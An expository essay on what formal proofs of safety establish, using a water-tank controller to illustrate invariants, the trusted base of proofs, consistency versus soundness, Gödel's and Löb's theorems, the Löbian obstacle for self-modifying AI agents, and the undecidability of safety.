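# Provability and truth in the formal verification of safety claims

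## What a proof of safety says

Formal verification uses formal logic and mathematics to prove that software or hardware meets a stated requirement. Engineers use it where mistakes are expensive or dangerous. Paulson's (2017) survey of the field opens with such mistakes, including a division error in the 1994 Pentium processor that forced Intel to recall millions of chips at a cost of $475 million. Programmers and logicians have since produced machine-checked proofs for floating-point algorithms, a C compiler and an operating-system kernel, and some researchers now hope to do the same for AI systems.

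A proof of safety shows that a stated bad event never happens in a mathematical model of a machine. The proof has the certainty of a theorem, but that certainty covers only the model. Applying the result to a real pump or computer takes further steps that are not part of the proof. A water tank is a simple example that shows where those steps are needed.

### Theories, derivations and checkers

A *theory*, or formal system, consists of a language with exact rules for what counts as a sentence, a set of axioms, and rules of inference for getting one sentence from others. For example, one rule allows us to infer the sentence "φ and ψ" from the two sentences φ and ψ. A *derivation*, or formal proof, is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The last sentence on the list is the theorem. Since the rules depend only on the form of sentences,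 not their meaning, a machine can always decide whether a given list is a derivation. Zach (2024), in *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science*, treats this as what makes a theory formalized. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished informal proofs, which have to convince an intelligent, skeptical human, from formal proofs, which are detailed enough for a computer to check.

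Formal proofs are so long that in practice a computer program, called a *proof checker*, has to check them. Whitehead and Russell, who tried to build mathematics up from logic, took hundreds of pages to reach a precursor of 1 + 1 = 2. According to Paulson, almost all the main interactive proof checkers borrow from a design by Robin Milner in which only a small core of code, the *kernel*, can create theorems. Users can write any automation they like around the kernel. Faulty automation may fail to find a proof, but it cannot make the kernel issue a false theorem.

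### Safety properties

A proof of safety is about a *model*, a mathematical description of the program, the machine and their surroundings, rather than the physical system itself. It shows that anything that behaves as the model describes also meets the *specification*, the formal statement of what the system must or must never do.

Lamport, who wanted to prove things about concurrent programs, divided specifications into *safety properties*, which require that something will not happen, and *liveness properties*, which require that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both formally in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A system has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set. The property is a safety property if every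 sequence outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into the set. This means the bad event happens at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards can undo it.

"The tank never overflows" is a safety property, and a single recording of water going over the rim refutes it. "The tank eventually fills" is a liveness property, which no finite recording can refute, since the tank might still fill later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, which means that a proof of safety usually covers only part of what a system's owner wants. For example, an empty tank whose pump never starts satisfies the safety property but never fills.

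### A tank that cannot overflow

For example, a pump might fill a 100-litre tank in steps, with a controller that sets the pump by the reading of a level sensor. At each step, the controller lets in at most 5 litres if the reading is 95 litres or less, and none if it is higher. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100 litres.

For the model, call the level L and the reading r. At the start L is somewhere between 0 and 100. At each step r = L, and the new level is L + a, where a is the amount the pump adds: 0 ≤ a ≤ 5 if r ≤ 95, and a = 0 if r > 95. (The model has no tap. Someone drawing water off would only lower the level, so for a claim about overflow the omission is harmless.)

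A run can go on forever, so a proof cannot follow it step by step. The standard solution is to use an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, is preserved by every step and rules out the bad event. For the tank, "0 ≤ L ≤ 100" is such a condition.

1. It holds at the start, because the model puts the starting level between 0 and 100.
2. Every step preserves it. Suppose 0 ≤ L ≤ 100 before some step. If L ≤ 95, then r ≤ 95 and the pump adds at most 5 litres, so the new level is at least 0 and at most 95 + 5 = 100. If L > 95, then r > 95, the pump adds nothing and the level stays where it was.
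3. It excludes the bad event, because an overflow is a level above 100.

By induction, the level is between 0 and 100 after any number of steps. The two short cases cover infinitely many runs because each is proved for an arbitrary level and an arbitrary amount of water.

Lamport's first worked example has the same structure but needs more care. One program, the producer, puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and another, the consumer, takes them out. The proof must show that the number of messages stays between 0 and b. That condition is too weak to serve as the invariant because the producer relies on two counters to decide when to wait. The producer raises one after adding a message, the consumer raises the other after removing one, and the producer waits while they differ by b. If the counters did not match the buffer's contents, the producer might add a message to a full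 buffer. Lamport therefore proved a stronger invariant that relates the counters to the number of messages, even when a message is already in the buffer but the producer has not yet raised its counter. He also had to show that no step of either program could make false a condition that the proof attached to the other.

The tank's controller is in the same position as the producer, because it acts on a reading and not on the water itself. Lamport could prove that the counters agree with the contents because both are part of his model of the program. The engineer assumed that the tank's reading agrees with its level, by writing r = L into the model, and nobody proved it.

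### Why testing cannot replace the proof

One could also test the tank by running it. Suppose the pump adds whole litres and the tank starts empty. At each of the first twenty steps the pump can then add any of six amounts, from 0 to 5 litres, so there are 6^20, or about 3.7 quadrillion, ways for those steps to go. Lamport argued that exhaustive testing is impossible for programs that run side by side because they have a huge number of possible execution sequences. A tester can try only some of the runs, and even if those all go well, another could end in disaster. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) takes up Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence. (In logicians' notation, Π1 marks a claim about every case, and Σ1 a claim that some case exists.) This asymmetry follows from the definition of a safety property, which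 must hold in every run, so one bad run refutes it but a good run shows nothing about the others.

Checking cases one by one can prove safety if it covers every case. In whole litres, the tank has only 101 possible levels, so a person could check all 581 steps that the controller allows from them and see that none leads above 100. Programs called model checkers automate verification by enumerating states in this way. Plain enumeration becomes impractical for large systems because a memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, and for 300 bits that number has 91 digits. The invariant covers all the states without listing them.

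### The same tank with a bad sensor

If the real sensor reads 4 litres low, it shows 95 litres when the true level is 99. The controller then lets in 5 more, which brings the total to 104, and 4 litres spill over the rim.

The proof is still valid. It shows that a tank never overflows if its reading equals its level and its controller obeys the rule, but this tank fails at least one of those conditions.

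A test might have missed the fault too. If the tank is filled from empty in full 5-litre steps, the level climbs to 95, where the sensor reads 91, so the pump adds another 5. At 100 the sensor reads 96 and the pump stops, with the tank full and nothing spilled. But if the tank already holds 4 litres when filling begins, the level reaches 99 after nineteen steps, and the twentieth takes it to 104, so the tank overflows.

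An engineer who knows about the error can repair the design. She has the controller stop the pump at any reading above 91, and she replaces "r = L" in the model with "the sensor reads at most 4 litres low". A reading of 91 or less now means a true level of at most 95, so the original argument holds. But the new proof depends on the new premise, and someone has to inspect the sensor to check it. If the sensor ages until it reads 6 litres low, the pump runs at a true level of 97 and the tank overflows again. Paulson calls it a misconception that formal proof eliminates the need for testing, and he treats checking the model as separate work, with methods ranging from professional judgement to systematic tests.

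### True, provable, accepted

Explaining how a theorem can be true while the tank overflows requires an account of truth. Alfred Tarski, in *Truth and Proof* (1969), began from the classical idea that a sentence is true when things are as it describes. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The left side of this equivalence names a sentence, and the right side is a claim about snow. Tarski showed that, for a language with exact rules, "true" can be defined so that every equivalence of this form follows. The definition must be written in a second, richer language, because a language that can speak of the truth of all its own sentences runs into the liar paradox, in which a sentence asserts its own falsity.

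Tarski's definition of truth does not help us find out which sentences are true. For the sentence "the three bisectors of every triangle meet in one point", it implies only that the sentence is true if they do meet and false if they do not. We need geometry to find out whether they meet. Tarski treats proof as a procedure for finding out whether a sentence is true, and as distinct from truth itself.

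Whether a sentence is true also depends on what its words stand for. Logicians call a choice of what they stand for an interpretation, or a *structure*, and say that a sentence is true *in* a structure (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Model Theory*). For example, "L never exceeds 100" is true if L stands for a sequence of numbers that obeys the tank equations, but false if L stands for the litres in the steel tank with the bad sensor. A derivation from the equations guarantees that the sentence is true in every structure in which the equations are true. (In first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not" and "for all", any sentence that is true in all those structures also has a derivation.) The equation r = L is false in the steel tank, so the guarantee does not apply there.

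The word "model" has two nearly opposite meanings here. Logicians use it for a structure that makes given sentences true, while engineers use it for a description of the system. The engineers' meaning is the one that matters for verification.

Let S be the sentence "every sequence of levels that obeys the tank equations stays at or below 100". S is *true* if every such sequence does stay there, which is a fact about numbers. S is *provable* in a theory if some derivation in that theory ends with S, which is a fact about finite lists of sentences. The checker has *accepted* S if a certain program returned "yes" for a certain file, which is an event in a computer. Usually S has all three properties or none of them, but there are exceptions. Tarski's article concludes that some true sentences have no proof. A theory with a false axiom proves false sentences, and a broken checker can accept a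 file that contains no derivation.

### Four places where proof and safety can part

Anyone who infers "the tank will not overflow" from "the checker accepted the proof" therefore has four things to worry about. Kang and Kim give a similar list.

1. *The checker.* Acceptance shows that a derivation exists only if the checker is sound, that is, only if it accepts nothing but real derivations in its theory. Imagine that the programmer who coded the rule for "and" forgot to have the code inspect the second premise. The checker would then accept "95 + 5 = 100 and 95 + 6 = 100". Paulson warns that an error in the code for an inference rule could let the system assert false statements as true, and developers have had to fix bugs with this effect in working checkers.

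2. *The theory.* A derivation shows that its last sentence is true if the theory is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements. A weaker demand is that the theory be *consistent*, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gottlob Frege's logic, from which he hoped to derive arithmetic, failed even the weaker demand. It had room for the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and Bertrand Russell saw that this set both is and is not a member of itself. From a contradiction every other sentence follows by elementary logic. A pump that adds 6 litres at a level of 95 overflows the tank, and in Frege's system one could nonetheless derive that it does not.

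3. *The specification.* The theorem can be true and the requirement wrong. Suppose the engineer had specified that the *reading* never exceeds 100. With the sensor 4 litres low, the highest level the tank can reach is 104, which reads as 100. So the real tank, bad sensor and all, satisfies the specification while it spills. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that even their general definition of safety was correct, because a "bad thing" is not a well-defined concept. The same goes for any particular bad thing that somebody wants to exclude. People have to read the formula and judge whether it is what they meant.

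4. *The model.* Here the tank's proof parted from the tank. Every model leaves things out. Paulson's examples are arithmetic that never rounds, encryption that nobody can break and hardware that is infinitely fast. Some omissions do no harm, like the missing tap, and it takes knowledge of the real system to tell which. Lamport's buffer has one as well: he assumed that reading or setting a counter is a single indivisible operation. He added that an easy change to the algorithm would let it work under a weaker assumption, at the price of a more complicated proof. On a machine that breaks the assumption, the original theorem is still true and the buffer has no guarantee.

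The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to count but that the proof does not itself establish. It includes the specification, the model, the checker and the theory. No further derivation can show that the specification captures what people wanted or that the model fits the physical system, since those are questions about people and the world. However, the checker is a program, so one can try to prove it correct. The consistency of the theory is a mathematical statement, so one can ask whether it has a proof, and in which theory.

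## When a proved safety statement is true

A consistent theory can still have false theorems, so a proof in a theory T generally shows that a statement is true only if T is sound. But if T is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, every safety statement it proves is true, even if T also proves falsehoods about other things. This is because a false safety statement always has a counterexample that a machine can check.

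### Consistency is enough for safety claims

A machine can run any program P on any input x for any number of steps s and check whether the bad event has happened. Kang and Kim write Viol(P, x, s) for "P, run on x for s steps, has violated the specification". The claim that P is safe, or Safe(P), means that Viol(P, x, s) is false for every x and every s. This is a *universal statement*, a claim that every number passes a mechanical check, because inputs are finite strings of symbols and numbers can code such strings. The water tank fits the pattern if its levels are whole litres. An input is then a starting level and a list of amounts to add, and the check adds them up under the controller's rule.

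The negation of Safe(P) is the statement that Viol(P, x, s) is true for some x and s. This is an *existential statement*, a statement that some number passes a mechanical check, so a single bad run is enough to prove it.

T can handle these checks if it includes Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory with axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication but no induction. A finished run of a program amounts to a finite chain of facts about particular numbers, and each fact can be derived from these axioms, just as 97 + 5 = 102 follows from the axioms for addition.

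Now suppose that T contains Robinson arithmetic and proves Safe(P), but P is not safe.

1. Since Safe(P) is false, there are an input x₀ and a number of steps s₀ for which Viol(P, x₀, s₀) is true.
2. A finite computation confirms this, so T proves Viol(P, x₀, s₀).
3. It follows in T that some input leads to a violation, which is the negation of Safe(P).
4. T therefore proves both Safe(P) and its negation, so T is inconsistent.

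A consistent T therefore never proves an unsafe program safe. Suppose we change the tank's controller so that the pump runs at any reading up to 97, and T still proves that the tank never overflows. If the tank holds 97 litres and takes in 5 more, T proves that 97 + 5 = 102 and that 102 is greater than 100. T then also proves that the tank can overflow, so T is inconsistent.

The argument holds even if the proof of Safe(P) uses false axioms about infinite sets, as long as T is consistent. However, it requires that a machine can check for violations in finitely many steps. No machine can do that when comparing two arbitrary real numbers, so a claim about exact, continuous water levels must first be restated in a checkable form.

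### Consistency is not enough for termination claims

Halting is a liveness property, so no finite run can refute the claim that a program halts, and the argument above does not apply. A consistent theory can prove that a program halts even when the program runs forever.

The standard example uses Peano arithmetic (PA), which is Robinson arithmetic plus induction. Con(PA) is the sentence "no derivation in PA ends in 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. Adding its negation, "PA is inconsistent", to PA as an axiom gives the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent if PA is. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA could refute it and so prove Con(PA). Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof if PA is consistent.

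Consider a program that goes through the derivations of PA in order of length and halts if it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, this program never halts. Yet PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that it halts, because ¬Con(PA) is the statement that such a derivation exists.

The same theory proves that the program halts at some step, yet for each number n it also proves that the program has not halted after n steps, which a machine can check. No derivation turns these theorems into a contradiction, because a derivation is finite and can rule out only finitely many steps individually.

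A consistent theory with a false axiom could prove that "after a sensor fault, the controller eventually shuts off the pump", even if the controller never does. An engineer who wants to rely on consistency alone can add a deadline, such as "within 10 steps". The requirement is then a safety property, because a machine can detect a violation by checking whether the pump is still running at the tenth step. Without a deadline, she needs more than consistency. Kang and Kim say that a theorem accepted by the proof checker Lean depends on the consistency of Lean's theory if the theorem is a universal statement, and on the theory's soundness otherwise.

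### A theory cannot prove its own consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies to many theories besides PA. It covers any theory whose axioms a machine can recognise and which contains enough arithmetic to reason about derivations. If such a theory is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. (His first theorem says that such a theory leaves some true sentences unproved, and the second gives an example.)

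"T is consistent" is a universal statement, because it means that no candidate derivation proves 0 = 1. It has the same form as a safety claim about the search program, with halting as the bad event. If T is consistent, the program is safe, but T cannot prove that it is.

If T contains as much arithmetic as PA, the four-step argument can be carried out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent and T proves Safe(P), then P is safe". The only missing premise is that T is consistent, which, by the theorem, T cannot prove.

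A proof of T's consistency in T would have been weak evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. The more serious problem is that any proof of T's consistency has to use something that T does not contain. Kang and Kim describe an endless regress, in which a stronger theory can prove T consistent but needs a still stronger theory to prove its own consistency. They still think it is worth trading many questions about safety, a new one for each program, for the single question of T's consistency, which all proofs in T share and people have studied for a century.

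### Relative consistency and the case of Lean

Logicians can still prove that T is consistent *if* some other theory U is. They usually do this by interpreting T's symbols as standing for objects of U, then proving in U that T's axioms are true of those objects and that T's rules preserve truth. A contradiction in T would then give a contradiction in U, so people who already trust U have the same reason to trust T.

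Lean is a good example because many people use it to check mathematics. Its theory is a type theory, in which every expression has a type and a proof is an expression whose type is the statement proved. Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis compared this theory with ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory) plus axioms saying that inaccessible cardinals exist. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by the operations of ZFC. ZFC cannot prove that any exist, if it is consistent. Assuming that one exists is enough to prove ZFC consistent. Carneiro states in his abstract, which *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) reproduces, that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add, for every number n, the axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals.

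He also calls this result optimal, because Lean can build structures that satisfy ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, for any n. If the extended set theory contained a contradiction, the derivation would be finite, so it would use the inaccessible-cardinal axioms only up to some n. Lean can build a structure in which every axiom used is true, so Lean would be inconsistent too. Therefore either both theories are consistent or neither is, and nobody can prove Lean consistent from a weaker assumption.

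Carneiro (2024) explains in *Lean4Lean* that the 2019 proof no longer applies directly to Lean 4, a near-complete rewrite that changed the theory, though other work covers some of the changes. He also reports an error in the thesis's proof that each expression has essentially one type. The proof sorted typing statements into numbered levels and needed a substitution to stay within the higher of two levels i and j, but it can go as high as i + j. Carneiro now lists the claim as a conjecture.

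According to him, the consistency result survives because the structure can be built without the faulty claim. But he still needs some form of the claim to prove that Lean's checking program is correct. The consistency proof was also written for human readers. Broekhoff listed eight stages in the verification of Lean, the last of which is a machine-checked consistency proof, and put the project at the fifth stage in January 2025.

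Machine-checked work has gone further for higher-order logic, the simpler theory behind several other proof checkers. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* used HOL Light, a checker whose kernel is about 400 lines long, to verify a detailed model of its own core. The model left out the rules for introducing definitions. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, added those rules and also verified an implementation of the kernel. By Gödel's theorem, a proof in HOL Light that higher-order logic is consistent must still either leave out part of that logic or assume something extra.

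### Löb's theorem and the system that installs proved components

An engineer who has a derivation of Safe(C) for a component C can install C and rely on the consistency of T. A system that installs components itself is a harder case. Suppose the tank installs a replacement controller C whenever someone submits a derivation of Safe(C) in T. The tank's makers want to prove, also in T, that this rule never lets in an unsafe controller. For that they need the principle that, for every C, if T proves Safe(C), then C is safe. This is a *reflection principle*, a claim made inside a theory that whatever the theory proves (here, about safety) is true.

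If T is consistent, it cannot prove that every controller it proves safe is safe. Take a controller C₀ that runs the pump at every step, whatever the sensor reads. T proves that C₀ is unsafe. If T also proved "if T proves Safe(C₀), then C₀ is safe", it would prove that T does not prove Safe(C₀). Since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, T would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent T. So the makers cannot show in T that their rule of accepting only controllers T proves safe excludes even C₀.

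Martin Löb proved a more general result in answer to a question from Leon Henkin. Löb's theorem says that T proves "if T proves A, then A" only when T already proves A. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) derives it in twelve lines from a few facts. The notation □A means "T proves A".

- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because checking a derivation is a finite computation.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
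- T proves that if □A, then □□A.
- For any A there is a sentence ψ that says "if T proves me, then A". More exactly, T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → A.

Suppose now that T proves □A → A.

1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → A), by the choice of ψ.
2. T therefore proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □A), by the first two facts.
3. Since T proves □ψ → □□ψ, it proves □ψ → □A.
4. Together with the supposition, this gives □ψ → A.
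5. But □ψ → A is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and hence also □ψ.
6. From □ψ and line 4, T proves A.

If A is the sentence 0 = 1, then □A → A says that T is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second theorem.

The makers of the tank can get around the problem once by adding "T is consistent" to T as an axiom. The counterexample argument can then be carried out in the stronger theory, which proves that the rule installs only safe controllers. This requires no new trust, since they already relied on the consistency of T when they installed a single proved controller. The problem returns if a new controller may have its own installation rule that accepts proofs in the stronger theory, because someone must then assume that the stronger theory is consistent too. If each system may approve only successors that use a weaker theory than its own, any finite number of such assumptions is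 eventually used up.

### Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents, and later replies

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for AI systems that build or rewrite other AI systems. They modelled "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Each agent acts only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. To approve a successor that follows the same rule, the agent must be able to infer that the successor's action will achieve the goal from the fact that the successor will have proved it. Löb's theorem blocks this inference if both agents use the same theory. They called this the Löbian obstacle.

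They also gave two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and no agent's theory falls below a fixed strength. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, found the constructions clever but nonstandard, and thought the problem as posed probably had no standard solution.

Weaver also considered easier cases, such as a machine M that builds an assistant to prove theorems in M's own theory. If the assistant reports that it has proved A, M cannot infer A from the report and has to check the proof line by line, even though M can be told in advance how the check will turn out. Weaver pointed out that the designers can fix this by changing M's instructions so that M treats "A is provable" as permission for whatever A would permit.

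The same fix fails when the condition for acting is "A(n) is true for every n". M may be able to prove that each A(n) is provable but not that A(n) is true for every n. In Weaver's example, A(n) is the statement that n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1 in M's theory. If n codes no such derivation, a finite check proves A(n). If n does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). M can follow this reasoning and conclude that each A(n) is provable. If M could also prove that A(n) is true for every n, it would have proved its own theory consistent.

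His own proposal adds a predicate "assertible", which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems are assertible, but it has no axiom that leads from "A is assertible" to A. The designers instruct the machine to treat "A is assertible" as permission for whatever A permits. This makes the machine usable, but trust rests on an instruction that the designers chose and the theory does not justify.

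Weaver's proof that no false sentence of arithmetic comes out as assertible requires the original theory to be sound. Consistency is not enough, because if the original theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Everything follows from 0 = 1, so a machine with these instructions would have permission to do anything.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) took a more practical approach by building a model of higher-order logic inside higher-order logic. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary, *New paper* (2015), they showed that certain statements are true in the outer logic if the inner one proves them. They extended this to a method for verifying a system that can replace itself, including its replacement mechanism, while always keeping some safety property. The method implements an idea from Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*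 about how an agent can reason reliably about successors more intelligent than itself. Löb's theorem still applies, so the outer logic has to assume something that the inner one lacks.

Others have tried to avoid the conditions of Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief fail for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. Those logics have an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which together with Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows everything. He proposes weaker axioms. These may suit a theory of idealised thinkers, but they do not help with formal proof, because the facts about □ in the derivation above are theorems about provability in T and hold whatever axioms we choose for □.

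In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider agents that weigh probabilities instead of demanding proofs. Stuart Armstrong had noted that the obstacle does not apply to such agents. Demski and colleagues sketch theorems on which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One theorem assumes, roughly, that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then so is each of its individual actions. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". Even if it were justified, the conclusion would concern what the agent expects to be best, so it would not rule out a violation the way a proof of Safe(C) does.

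A commenter on Demski's 2024 post *seeking collaborators* suggested working on systems with a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the rest becomes more capable. This looks like the most useful advice for proofs of safety. If the checker, the theory and the installation rule stay fixed, people outside the system can prove the rule safe once, in a slightly stronger theory, and no component has to prove that the theory used to approve it is sound.

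### How much the doubt matters

For an ordinary safety proof, an inconsistent theory is probably the smallest remaining risk. A derivation is finite and uses only some of the theory's axioms. The counterexample argument also works for the smaller theory made up of those axioms and Robinson arithmetic, so only that theory has to be consistent. The tank's proof needs only addition, comparison and one induction, so it could be redone in PA if someone found a contradiction in ZFC with inaccessible cardinals.

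Experience also suggests that errors are more likely to come from the checking program than from a contradiction in the theory. Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, but that some appeared in Lean 4 after its developers added features for speed. Those bugs, like the ones that Kang and Kim describe from 2026, were faults in the checking program, not contradictions in Lean's theory.

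Doubts about consistency deserve more attention when users add their own axioms. Suppose the tank's engineer decides that the sensor reads exactly 4 litres low and adds r = L − 4 to her assumptions, but forgets to delete r = L. If she entered both as axioms, her theory is now inconsistent and proves that any tank is safe. If she wrote them into the theorem as conditions, the theory is still consistent and the theorem is true, but no sequence of levels satisfies both equations, so the theorem applies to no tank. She can catch either mistake by trying to write down one run that meets all her assumptions.

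## Safe systems that cannot be proved safe

If a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves a program safe, the program is safe. But for every such theory T whose axioms a machine can recognise, there are safe programs that T cannot prove safe. This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Several authors have drawn conclusions about AI from this and related results, and some of those conclusions go beyond what the theorems establish.

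### A valve that opens on a contradiction

Suppose a tank has a drain valve that must never open. A program searches the derivations in T and opens the valve only when it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. Like the search program for PA, this program is safe if and only if T is consistent, so if T is consistent, it cannot prove the program safe. Anyone who relies on proofs in T should still expect the valve to stay shut.

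Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a machine of this kind for ZFC with 7,910 states. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an unlimited tape and a finite number of internal states. They expected a machine that worked directly from the axioms of ZFC to need a huge number of states, so theirs searches instead for a counterexample to a statement about graphs that, according to Harvey Friedman, implies that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the machine runs forever. They conceded in a footnote that a direct search for contradictions might do as well or better, citing unpublished work by Stefan O'Rear as some evidence.

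Others have since found much smaller machines. The record list in bbchallenge's *Logical independence*, a page of a wiki on small Turing machines, ends with a 230-state machine that Elliot Glazer found with ChatGPT's help in October 2026. According to bbchallenge, nobody has published a proof of the result by Friedman on which the 7,910-state machine relies, and only some of the later entries have a formal verification.

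The valve argument uses Gödel's second theorem, but a program that refers to itself gives the first theorem directly. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) describes a machine M that lists the theorems of T and stops if it finds the theorem "M never stops". Such a machine exists because the recursion theorem lets a programmer write programs that use their own code. We can adapt M so that it looks for the theorem "M never opens the valve" and opens the valve if it finds it.

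1. Suppose T proves that M never opens the valve.
2. M's search eventually reaches that theorem, so M opens the valve.
3. T has then proved an unsafe program safe, which a consistent theory never does.

So if T is consistent, it has no such theorem. M searches forever and the valve stays shut, but T cannot prove that it does. Gödel's theorem is usually stated to include that T does not prove the opposite either. For this M, that requires more than consistency, because a consistent theory with a false axiom, such as PA + ¬Con(PA), can prove that the valve opens.

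The three steps above prove that M is safe, but they assume that T is consistent. A theory that adds this assumption to T as an axiom can prove M safe, but it can't prove the safety of the corresponding program built for the new theory. Every safe program can be proved safe in some theory. For example, ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves the safety of a valve program that searches PA's proofs.

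A program that has not been proved safe may still be provably safe. Yedidia and Aaronson also built a machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) has a counterexample. A valve that opens when that machine halts is safe if the conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but it may well have a proof in ZFC.

### No procedure sorts all programs

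No verifier can read any program and always answer "safe" or "unsafe" correctly. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives an informal argument for this that also applies to the tank. We can write a controller that runs the verifier on the controller's own code. The verifier is wrong if it answers "safe", because the controller then runs the pump at every step until the tank overflows. It is also wrong if it answers "unsafe", because the controller then leaves the pump off forever.

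The more common proof starts from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually halts. For any program e, we can build a controller that simulates e with the pump off and, if the simulation ends, runs the pump until the tank overflows. This controller is unsafe if e halts and safe if e runs forever. A procedure that decided safety would therefore also decide halting.

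Kang and Kim state two conditions for this reduction. Some program must violate the specification, and running a simulation before that program must neither cause a violation nor prevent the program's own. The requirement "the pump is off at the tenth step" does not meet the second condition, because a long simulation would delay the unsafe behaviour past the tenth step. This requirement can be decided by running the program for ten steps on every input it could read in that time.

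Many authors instead cite Rice's theorem, the result that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of the function a program computes. (A property is trivial if all such functions have it or none do.) Kang and Kim avoid it because an escape is an event during a run, and two controllers could compute the same final output even though one of them floods the floor before it finishes.

Undecidability gives another proof that T misses some safe programs. Suppose T proved every safe program safe. We could then decide whether a program P is safe by alternating between two searches, one for a derivation of Safe(P) and one for a run of P that violates the specification. One of them would have to succeed, and if T is consistent, the result would be correct. Since no procedure decides safety, T cannot prove every safe program safe. It misses infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely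 many, we could add them to the procedure as a list of exceptions and still decide safety.

### What undecidability leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that sorts *all* programs into safe and unsafe, but a particular program may still have a proof of safety. The proof for the tank's controller, for example, takes a few lines. Kang and Kim call it a misreading of the theorem to conclude that nobody can prove a sufficiently complex program safe.

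The theorem also allows a verifier that sometimes declines to answer. Suppose a verifier accepts a program if it finds a derivation of the program's safety within a day, and otherwise declines. If T is consistent, every program it accepts is safe. Now change the contrary controller so that it floods the tank if the new verifier accepts it and leaves the pump off otherwise. The verifier has to decline, so the pump stays off and the controller is safe. T can prove this with a derivation that records the verifier's whole unsuccessful search, but finding that derivation takes more than a day. The buyer of a pump loses little when a verifier does not accept such a program, because she can buy a different controller.

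Research on small Turing machines shows how particular cases can be solved even though the general problem is undecidable. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the *busy beaver* problem to illustrate how hard it is to predict what a program will do. A busy beaver is a machine that writes the most symbols, or in another version runs the longest, among machines with the same number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt. No procedure finds the busy beavers for every number of states. At the time, the longest-running five-state machine known to halt did so after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it.

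bbchallenge's *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* has since settled the five-state case by ruling out every machine that might have run longer before halting. *TMBR* (2026), also from bbchallenge, reports that a leading theory conference accepted the paper. For six states, work on the unsettled machines continues. At 230 states, if the latest record is right, ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) can no longer settle the question. If ZF proved how long the longest-running 230-state machine runs before halting, one could run Glazer's machine for that many steps, see that it had not halted, and so prove in ZF that it never will. The limit of what ZF can settle is therefore at some unknown point between 5 and 230 states.

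### What Hoare's rules leave to arithmetic

A program can lack a proof because either the rules for reasoning about programs or the underlying mathematics is too weak. Stephen Cook showed in 1978 that, for a standard set of rules, the cause is always the underlying mathematics.

Tony Hoare published the rules in 1969, and *Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds* (Silva, Barbosa and Florido, 2022) summarises them. The notation {P} Q {R} means that if P is true before program Q runs, and Q ends, then R is true afterwards. For an assignment x := a, R is true afterwards if R with a in place of x is true beforehand. For example, L ≤ 100 is true after L := L + 5 if L + 5 ≤ 100 is true before it, that is, if L ≤ 95, which is the threshold in the tank's controller. For a loop, the prover has to supply an invariant. Applying the rules turns a claim about a program into claims about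 numbers, such as "if L ≤ 95, then L + 5 ≤ 100".

Cook proved that these rules are *relatively complete*. They derive every true statement {P} Q {R}, provided that the language can express the conditions needed between steps and that we can use every true statement of that language as a premise. Arithmetic can express those conditions, but no theory with mechanically recognisable axioms proves all the truths of arithmetic, so in practice we can never use all of them as premises.

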